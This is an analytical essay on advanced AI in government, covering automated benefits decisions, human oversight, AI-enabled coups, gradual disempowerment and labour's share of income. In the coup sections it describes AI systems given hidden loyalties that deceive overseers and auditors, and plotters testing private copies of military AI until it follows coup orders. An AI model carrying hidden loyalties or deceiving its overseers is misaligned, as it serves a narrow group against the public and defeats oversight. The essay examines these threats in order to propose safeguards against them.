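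The single system is probably cheaper, but it concentrates control. A minister who wanted to cut off benefits to a hostile town would need to make only one change to the instructions, whereas today she would need many officials to cooperate. Lazar and Cuéllar write that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton". Separate agents could preserve some of the checks if, for example, the one that approves payments answered to a different authority from the one that audits them. But if the same AI model does both jobs, the auditor may miss the same errors as the system it is auditing. A small group could also use such a bureaucracy to seize power, a danger that needs fuller treatment.

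Obedient officials can be good for democracy. Voters elect governments to change things, and officials sometimes delay lawful policies because they dislike them or can't be bothered. Bullock and colleagues suggest that one benefit of AI could be to carry out legislators' decisions more faithfully. But a fully obedient bureaucracy, like a company run by obedient agents, might also carry out unlawful orders. The Berlin civil servants who refused to work for Wolfgang Kapp in 1920 had to judge for themselves that he was not the chancellor.

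### What governments have delegated so far

Governments have so far mostly used AI to handle information. Bullock and colleagues cite a US inventory of more than 1,000 federal uses of AI, including forecasting crop yields, translating, detecting fraud and sorting public comments. When they wrote in early 2025, the inventory listed no agents that carried out varied and complex tasks on their own.

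The best-known experiments since then have been modest or hard to judge. In early 2025 an engineer from DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model read only the opening part of each contract and greatly overstated the value of some, though staff reviewed its list before cancelling anything. That year the UK government announced plans to test AI agents that would help people with tasks such as finding work. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts. The official decree made Rama responsible for Diella, and we can't tell from the system's title how many contracts it decides. Even a complete list of such projects would not show how often officials overrule the software.

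The measured benefits of AI in government are mixed. In late 2024 the UK government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. Bullock and colleagues describe a field test in which a model identified fake companies in tax records. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the results and often responded late or not at all. These tests all involved tools that assist officials, so they provide little evidence about agents that replace officials, which could save more money and do more damage.

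### AI in elections and consultations

AI could help citizens deal with the state. An agent could help a family find out which benefits it qualifies for, or explain a planning proposal to the people who live next door. It could also have checked the arithmetic in a Robodebt letter for the woman who received it. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that agents could also act as advocates and help people organise against government overreach, if access to the best models is open enough.

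AI could also let governments consult millions of people in detail. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that predict their views on policy and might vote on their behalf. They suggest that a twin that was right 99% of the time would be a reasonable proxy for someone without the time to take part. In a referendum where twins voted for ten million people, a 1% error rate would mean 100,000 wrong votes. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but errors that favoured one side could decide a close result, which would give whoever trained the twins more influence than any voter.

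People also change their minds when they argue with one another, and a prediction based on their past opinions leaves that out. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that citizens who hand their participation to a proxy may lose a meaningful part of public life. Lazar and Cuéllar go further and argue that people can't outsource setting the agenda, forming opinions and making the final choice without undermining what makes these activities worthwhile.

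Public consultations are already easy to flood with fake comments. When the US telecoms regulator asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI agents could make each fake comment different and well argued. Officials would then need AI to read them all, and people who wrote their own comments would have little reason to think anyone had noticed them.

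### Will governments treat human judgment as a bottleneck?

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions will come to see human deliberation as an "expensive bottleneck" and remove it. Each time they bypass people, the remaining staff get less practice at making decisions, which strengthens the case for relying on AI. Eventually nobody in the institution can challenge the AI's decisions, although elections continue and ministers still sign the papers. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people can contest decisions and the institution must reserve some attention for high-impact problems.

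Those numbers should carry almost no weight, because they come from equations that Sahoo chose and no data from a real government support them. The mechanism is more plausible than the dates. Staff were the bottleneck at the tax department that failed to act on its list of fake companies, and a finance minister might well conclude that the software should cancel the companies' registrations itself. Robodebt also saved money by cutting out staff investigations. An agency that automates gets the savings immediately, while claimants bear most of the cost of its errors unless a court makes the agency pay.

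But governments keep many slow procedures on purpose, such as juries, parliamentary debates and planning hearings. They also sometimes abandon automation. Australia gave up Robodebt, and NL Times reported in February 2026 that the Dutch police had discontinued an algorithm for predicting crime. The pressure to remove people is likely to be strongest in high-volume work such as benefits, tax and visas, where ministers have little stake in individual cases that matter enormously to the people involved. It should be weaker where politicians want credit for a decision or where courts require a hearing.

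Sahoo proposes that the law should require people to deliberate over high-impact decisions, even when AI would be faster, so that they keep the ability to do so. The delay would harm some people, such as those waiting for an asylum decision. The requirement makes more sense for setting policy, where a few months of argument may prevent years of harm, than for deciding every individual claim.

### Reasons, appeals and human review

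People can challenge an official's decision because the law requires her to act within her powers, give reasons and answer to a court. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that these standards still assume a human official, even where agencies use AI to interpret and carry out policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that agencies tell people when they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language and provide a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that agencies publish their rules and algorithms so independent experts can examine them, and suggested giving a body the power to audit them.

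Reasons help most when they are specific. A letter that said "we divided your yearly income by 26" would have shown many people exactly what was wrong. Advanced AI could easily write such explanations, but Bullock and colleagues caution that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Officials also sometimes give reasons that aren't their real ones. A court can deal with both problems by checking whether the stated reasons fit the evidence and the law, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

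Appeals depend on people having the time, confidence and knowledge to bring them, and a successful appeal may fix only one case. Australians who successfully challenged Robodebt debts at a tribunal had those debts set aside, but the department kept sending the same letters to others. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the responsible departments identify tribunal decisions that raise wider legal problems and report them to senior officials. Class actions can also help people who never appeal, although in this case they depended on a law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won.

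Having a person check each automated decision may not prevent mistakes, although it is the usual remedy. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who took the need for such checks to be the Royal Commission's basic message. The Dutch scandal happened even though officials examined the claims that the model flagged. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they got. Staff could overrule it but did so in fewer than one case in 100, partly because they were short of time and worried about what their supervisors would say. The low rate could also mean that the software was usually right. But in 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argued that such policies can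 make things worse by making bad software seem legitimate.

Green argues that agencies should show that human oversight works before they rely on it. They could test this by inserting deliberately wrong decisions into reviewers' work and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Reviewers would also need protection from managers who dislike delays. Keeping reviewers competent may be the hardest part, because officials learn to recognise a genuine claim by deciding many claims. An agency that automates nearly all its cases will eventually have nobody qualified to check them.

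## Could a few people use AI to take or keep control of a state?

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally, or to keep it after losing an election, needs help from many people, including soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the country running. Any of them can refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would use AI in place of these people. This differs from gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone plotting to take power.

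### Why coups have needed willing people

In a military coup, officers use or threaten force to remove a government. In an executive coup, a leader who legally took office removes the checks on his power, often over several years. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

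Coup plotters often need only a small part of the army. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson explains this with political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a broadcaster, announce that the army supports them, and hope nobody contradicts them. If each unit believes the others have already joined, the coup can succeed even if most soldiers dislike it.

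The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed on its third day because too many people would not cooperate. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the Soviet Union. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it. Some tank crews joined him, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the building. State television, which the plotters supposedly controlled, showed Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank.

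Refusal doesn't always stop a leader. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership arrested him and found other commanders, and in June the army killed at least several hundred people. A leader can succeed despite refusals if enough others obey. But he can rarely be sure how many will obey, and that uncertainty probably prevents many attempts.

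### How AI could replace accomplices

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. This is far beyond today's agents. They also expect such AI to be plentiful. They take an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and companies use about 40% of that capacity:

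10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations per second

Nobody knows how much computation a human brain does, but estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. The low figure is about the size of a large country's army. AI might turn out to be much less efficient than a brain, in which case the company could run fewer copies.

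A leader could use these AI workers in place of human accomplices if they were loyal to him, meaning that developers had trained them to put his instructions first. A head of state might arrange this openly. He is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he could argue that military AI should obey him, just as drones already follow the orders they receive. Davidson thinks current US law might allow this, though it would go against the purpose of the constitution.

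AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve a ministry or an army while secretly working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to benefit. If AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the military buys. At present, it would be very hard to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because the deceptions that developers can train into AI are crude and the work would involve many people.

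AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that executives might hold back out of fear of their own AI. An executive who succeeded in giving an AI system a hidden loyalty would know that it could deceive people about its aims, and should worry that it was deceiving him too. Davidson replied that the company might have better tests than outsiders and so trust the system. But he accepted that a company that feared its own AI would be slower to offer it to the military, which would make a coup harder.

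A few people might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably never release the most dangerous abilities to the public. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use of the best model, and a president could do the same on grounds of national security. If AI had replaced the researchers at the company, few people would know what the best model could do.

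These conditions make one another more likely. A president with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it how to get obedient robots into the army, and an executive could use it to hide an AI system's loyalty to him from auditors. But a coup may not require all of the conditions. Davidson thinks openly obedient military robots would be enough for a head of state, since it takes no brilliant strategy to see how he could use them in a coup.

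### Routes to power

The most direct route is a military coup with autonomous weapons. A commander might control the weapons legally, or someone might hack them or exploit a hidden loyalty built into them. Plotters would not need a whole automated army, since human coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Davidson suggests that 10% of the machines might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming machines to do nothing when their orders are unclear, which designers may consider safe, could therefore help whoever moved first in a coup.

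A company might instead build its own force. Private armies have taken many people and a lot of time to build, so governments notice them. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that replaces all its workers with AI and builds a huge number of automated factories. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the factories make small attack drones. This is the least convincing route, because the company would need an enormous technical lead and a government that let it build the factories. Davidson also calls corporate coups more speculative. US fruit companies helped to arrange coups in Central America, but he knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged one. Arms makers have needed soldiers to use their weapons, and each has been only one of several suppliers. He argues that AI could change both.

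There are much better precedents for an elected leader eroding checks on their power. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with his supporters. By 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian. An elected leader could use advanced AI to monitor opponents more closely, enforce minor laws selectively against them, and replace reluctant officials, including those who run elections. But Chávez and his successor found enough willing people without AI, so AI would matter most in countries where officials and soldiers would otherwise refuse to cooperate.

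### How concentrated is AI now?

Exclusive access is easier to obtain if few organisations can build or run the best AI. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a UN body. The panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz and colleagues. The figures are based on where the clusters are located, regardless of who owns or uses them, and exclude smaller and undisclosed clusters.

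Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said on 19 November 2026 that five technology companies owned more than 70% of global AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times (*AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*). He cited no source in the reported remarks, but the figure probably came from the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI converts different chips into H100 equivalents using their maximum speeds, which are only a rough guide to how useful the chips are. It also has to infer who bought many of the chips, partly from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending.

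Owning compute is different from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies, and Google and Meta use much of their own for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total.

None of these figures measures how many people can use the best models without supervision, which matters most for a coup. Five competing owners are much less dangerous than one, but all five are American, and most of the known large clusters are in the United States. Emergency powers or pressure on a few companies might therefore give a US president control over much of the world's AI compute, which no chief executive could easily gain.

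### Would rivals, foreign states or slow adoption prevent it?

Rival AI companies could check one another's models and warn the government about a plot. Davidson and colleagues agree, but expect the number of leading developers to fall because costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead. This is a forecast, and even two leading companies would help a good deal. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. Rivals are less useful against a head of state who acts openly, because they can't install their own software on the army's robots.

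Foreign governments could refuse to recognise the new rulers, impose sanctions or help their opponents. Davidson and colleagues accept that outside powers might stop a coup leader who controlled only one country from keeping power indefinitely. They worry more about a coup in the country with the best AI, because that country might become too powerful for others to resist. Foreign rivals also give armies a reason to automate quickly, which could make a coup more likely.

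Armies may adopt autonomous weapons slowly, since they test equipment carefully and already worry about spies. Davidson and colleagues reply that a war, or the fear of one, could lead them to cut corners. But Davidson points out that an automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems working together, and that military contractors might notice suspicious designs. A company might find it impossible to make all those systems serve its chief executive. This objection is fairly strong against hidden loyalties but weaker against a commander who can order the army to give him control.

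Nobody has ever attempted a coup of this kind, so there is no record of how often one would succeed. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might take two steps, each with a probability of about 40%, which gives 16%. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher because either a president or a company might try. The estimate expresses how worried he is, and policymakers should not treat it as a measurement. The case for precautions rests instead on how much damage a successful coup would do, and many of the precautions would be useful anyway.

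### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could train government and military AI to obey the law and refuse orders that break it. Every copy would then refuse, as with company agents trained not to falsify accounts, and a robot has no family for a dictator to threaten. Davidson and colleagues recommend this training and want independent teams to test the systems in a very wide range of scenarios before armies use them.

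In a coup, both sides usually claim to be the lawful government. AI systems would have to decide between them, perhaps with little information. Officers may also not trust AI to overrule a commander in battle. A leader could use AI to write a convincing legal justification for his orders. Executive coups are even harder to recognise, because each step may be legal. Venezuela's legislature passed a law to enlarge the supreme court, so an AI system trained only to obey the law might well have helped with the enlargement.

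Plotters could also find out in advance whether the machines would follow their orders. A general can't safely rehearse a coup with his battalions, because someone would probably report him. If he had a private copy of the software that controls his drones, he could test it in thousands of simulated coups and keep changing the orders until it followed them. Uncertainty about whether his forces would obey would then deter him much less than it does today. Armies should therefore prevent anyone from testing or changing the software alone.

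AI that strictly obeys the law could also do harm. Filan pointed out that the American colonies broke the law when they declared independence from Britain. Davidson agreed that AI could make today's laws too hard to escape, and suggested training it to predict how supreme court judges would rule if they acted reasonably and in good faith. That might help where the courts are independent. In a dictatorship, a law-abiding police robot would enforce the dictator's laws, including those that a human officer might ignore.

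### Safeguards and the dispute over access

Splitting up control of autonomous weapons would do more to prevent a coup than relying on the machines' judgment. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should be able to command enough of these weapons to seize power. Junior officers could each control a small number of them, as they do with soldiers now, or several senior people could have to approve any large operation. Armies could also buy AI from more than one developer and fit weapons with an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI.

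They also suggest, more tentatively, that governments could ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against their own citizens and leave the suppression of any uprising to human soldiers. This is one of the better proposals, because soldiers could still refuse orders, as those who stopped the Moscow coup did, and because outsiders could easily see a violation, since an armed robot on a city street is much harder to hide than a flaw in its software. The ban would not cover surveillance, though, and a government that could find and arrest organisers early might rarely need to fire on a crowd.

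Hidden loyalties would require different precautions. Independent auditors would need access to a model's inner workings and training data, and developers would need security measures that apply even to their chief executives. Companies could divide the work of developing a model among several human teams, so that nobody could alter it alone. These checks would also help catch AI that had developed harmful aims by accident. But auditors may miss problems if their own AI is much weaker than the system they are examining.

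A leader who wanted to seize power might remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would take power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent many attempts. They also say that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself. But it can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when Google left Project Maven. Contract terms would therefore restrain a government only if all the capable suppliers insisted on them or the law required them.

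People who worry about coups and people who worry about terrorism tend to disagree about who should have access to powerful AI. Wide access makes it harder for a small group to outwit everyone else, but also gives criminals and hostile states more dangerous tools. This trade-off is hardest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence notes that developers of these models can't take access away from users, which protects countries that depend on foreign technology, but that they also have almost no way to stop misuse.

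Davidson ranks coups above AI-assisted biological attacks by terrorists, though he says he has not compared them in depth. He argues that many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI, whereas very few people want to kill everyone. That is a reason to take coups seriously, but releasing everything could still be unsafe, since a small number of attackers could do enormous harm.

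Davidson and colleagues would make most AI abilities public, including help with political strategy where possible, but share hacking tools first with the people who protect critical systems. They would not share military abilities widely, and they want several government bodies to oversee how anyone, including a private company, develops and uses them. For the most dangerous abilities, limited sharing with oversight is more sensible than secrecy or general release, because an opposition party or a court's experts can expose a plot without every citizen being able to design a weapon. General release would also equalise power less than it seems to. A citizen running a downloaded model on one computer could not match a company running a million copies of the same model, so access to compute matters as well.

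The same dispute arises over proposals for a single national AI project. Merging the leading developers could slow a dangerous race and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models, but it would put the best AI under one chain of command. Davidson prefers several closely regulated companies, but says a carefully designed national project could be safer than current arrangements, because so little now prevents an executive or a president from misusing advanced AI.

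These safeguards depend on courts, legislatures and companies that can say no to a leader. Davidson thinks there is a very high risk that the rulers of China and Russia will use AI to make their power permanent, and says he sometimes feels hopeless about preventing it. Other countries could refuse to sell the most capable systems to China and Russia, but he expects this would only delay the problem, because China will eventually develop its own systems and could sell them to other autocracies.

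## Would governments still serve people whose work they no longer need?

A government could stop looking after its people without a coup. If advanced AI did most of the work, ministers would have less financial reason to keep people healthy and educated, even if elections went on as before. People would have to rely more on votes, courts and the goodwill of whoever governed them.

### The case for gradual disempowerment

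Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about whole societies, in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting, and partly without trying, because the systems run on human work and thinking.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
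4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Harm in one system can spread to others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If enough systems go wrong together, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The third claim matters most. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that needs people less also loses less by ignoring them or taking away their liberties, even though a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Strikes lose force when employers don't need the strikers. The sixth claim is the most speculative because it assumes that several systems fail badly at once and that nobody reverses the damage in time.

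Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but decide less. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People would be twice as rich, but AI systems would direct the other four-fifths. Politics could also look healthy, with less crime and corruption, while ministers rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones. For culture, they draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing traditional art but little influence over the countries they live in.

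In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy. Companies running AI might outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing. A government might treat its citizens mainly as a security risk. Harmful ideologies might also do more damage. In the past they tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading them after those communities were gone.

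The economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. A remedy in one system can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state instead of employers, which gives the state economic leverage over them. And because ministers and executives have similar reasons to replace people with AI, a government may be automating its own offices just when people most need it to restrain companies.

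The tobacco case also supports the opposite view. Governments eventually restricted advertising and taxed cigarettes heavily, and smoking fell in many countries. These measures came decades late, but doctors and campaigners won them mostly through evidence, lawsuits and votes, without threatening to withhold their work.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025 the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that powerful institutions look after people both because people make them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. The first reason is weaker in a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, not on taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine claim that those who earn their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people, as the rulers of some oil states did, and they call this the intelligence curse.

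They illustrate this with teachers. Schools could lose funding even if many parents still wanted a human teacher when AI taught just as well, because a treasury that expects no taxes from the pupils' future wages has less reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need workers, soldiers and officials, whereas AI could keep improving until it replaced all of them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline could start before AI can do the work, because employers and students will stop investing in training for occupations they expect AI to take over.

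The argument about schools assumes that governments built them to make people productive. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after outbreaks of mass violence, to teach children to obey. A state that didn't need workers might therefore still want schools, though not necessarily schools that would help people hold it to account.

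Garfinkel (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Is democracy a fad?*. He expects automation to weaken democracy in two ways. Elites would have less to fear from refusing people's demands, because strikes would achieve nothing and machines could put down protests. They would also have more to lose by giving in, because voters might well demand radical redistribution if most people lived on welfare payments while a few owned the machines. He draws on both explanations of democracy's rise, elites' fear of the public and lower inequality, and expects automation to reverse both conditions.

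Garfinkel thinks that dictatorship is more likely than not to become the normal form of government again, on a timescale of centuries. One of his reasons is that democracy is recent, and trends that have lasted only two centuries often reverse. This reason is fairly weak, because mass literacy is about as recent as mass democracy, and few people expect literacy to disappear.

### A budget with few workers

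Suppose a country's total income is 100 and the government taxes all of it at 30%. If workers earn 60 and the owners of capital earn 40, workers pay 18 of the 30 that the government collects. If AI reduces workers' income to 10 and raises owners' income to 90, workers pay 3. The government still collects 30, but the share of revenue that workers could withhold falls from 60% to 10%.

Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so the same change would also leave them short of money. More generally, if L is labour's share of income, t_L the tax rate on labour and t_K the tax rate on capital, then:

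workers' part of revenue = t_L × L ÷ (t_L × L + t_K × (1 − L))

| Tax on labour / capital | Labour's share of income | Paid by workers | Paid by owners | Total revenue | Workers' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% | 60% | 18 | 12 | 30 | 60% |
| 30% / 30% | 10% | 3 | 27 | 30 | 10% |
| 35% / 20% | 60% | 21 | 8 | 29 | 72% |
| 35% / 20% | 10% | 3.5 | 18 | 21.5 | 16% |

With the unequal rates, the government loses about a quarter of its revenue. It couldn't make this up by taxing the remaining workers harder. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of national income:

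maximum = L ÷ (1 + ε × L)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of national income when labour's share is 60%, but less than 10% when labour's share is 10%.

The budget leaves out a good deal. Some workers own capital through their pensions, so they would pay part of the owners' tax. People without jobs still pay sales taxes, although partly with money the state has given them. Growth would also soften the change. If total income trebled, workers in the second row would pay 9, which is half of what they used to pay rather than a sixth. Even now, workers cannot easily withhold income tax, because employers usually deduct it from their pay, so their real threat is to stop working.

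If a few companies paid most of the tax, their owners would gain leverage over the government. Each company could threaten to move abroad, and a finance minister might consult them before consulting voters.

The example also assumes that the country has AI profits to tax, and the comparison with oil is weakest here. Oil has to be extracted in the country that owns it, but a company in California can sell AI services in Kenya and book the profits in Ireland. Many governments could lose taxes on wages and gain little in return. They would be poor and might need public cooperation as much as ever, with less to offer in return, whereas oil rulers became independent of their people.

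### What happened in oil states

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the more a country relied on oil, the less democratic it was. He suggested that governments with oil money could keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduced demands for accountability, and could also pay for stronger security forces. He also suggested that oil made countries rich without moving many people into the kinds of work and education that had encouraged democracy elsewhere.

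Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They argued that comparing countries at one time can mislead, because Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy even without oil. So they followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

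Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and governments became rich from it only once they took control of the industry. If that is right, a valuable resource frees a government from depending on its people only if the government gets the money. Companies own most AI today. A government that nationalised it, or came to live on taxing it, would be closer to an oil state than a government whose AI companies paid little tax.

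Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle took the oil money. Most Omanis do not live in abject poverty, although Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of rentier states such as Oman do.

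The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan was fighting a serious rebellion in the early 1970s, and spending on ordinary people helped keep the rest of the country loyal. A ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might not need to buy loyalty. Omanis got clinics and schools but little say in government, since the sultan still rules and political parties are illegal. This suggests public services could survive citizens' loss of leverage more easily than political participation could.

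Norway is the best counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, independent courts and a critical press. It put its oil income into a public fund that by 2025 was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. It remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. In 2019, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

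That is encouraging for today's established democracies, but Norway is only a partial test of the argument. Oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, and the state still needs Norwegians as taxpayers, nurses and soldiers. No country has yet stopped needing most people's work, so there is no precedent for a democracy surviving that change.

### Why elites shared power, and whether they could take it back

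In 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson offered a theory of why European elites extended the vote. An elite facing a possible revolution could promise to share wealth, but the threat of revolution usually passes, and the poor knew the elite could then break its promise. Giving them the vote was more convincing because it let them set taxes themselves, even in later years when they could no longer revolt.

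Some evidence fits the theory. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938 after revolutions elsewhere in Europe, which presumably made their own elites nervous. The theory explains women's suffrage less well. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 through petitions and campaigning, and nobody expected them to revolt.

For Garfinkel's argument to hold in existing democracies, elites would have to take the vote away or make it meaningless, which is harder than refusing to grant it. People who already have votes can use them against politicians who try. Judges, party officials and journalists also have reason to resist, because their careers depend on the system. But Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that the vote protected people partly because elites stood to lose a lot by overturning it, and AI could reduce those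 losses. Existing democracies therefore start from a stronger position than societies that never had the vote, though they cannot count on keeping it.

### Has dependence on workers fallen yet?

Workers' share of business income in the United States is at about its lowest recorded level. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts the official third-quarter figure at 53.0% of output, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had earlier published slightly lower figures for the second quarter, 52.9% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and then 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), so it has presumably revised them upwards since. On a separate Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's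 *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The outlet adds that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers.

The difference between these numbers and the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give does not show that labour's share has just collapsed, because the figures come from different datasets. The Bureau's measure leaves out farms, government, non-profit organisations and households, and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work. The Commerce Department counts only employees, but across the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues use a third dataset. Each series can show a trend, but their levels are not comparable.

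The fall in labour's share is real, but it began long before today's AI. GDN Online attributes the decades-long fall to weaker unions and companies moving factories abroad, and more recently to automation and possibly AI. The latest quarters do not clearly show an AI effect either. Labour's share equals the labour cost of each unit of output divided by its price. In the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unit labour costs in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 1.3% while prices rose at 7.0%, which accounts for nearly all of that quarter's fall. Workers lost ground mainly because prices rose faster than their pay. Companies still needed their time, as hours worked rose slightly.

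The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Companies seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

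Economists disagree about why junior hiring has fallen. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he thinks remote work is a more likely explanation than AI. An analysis by the New York Fed also pointed to remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

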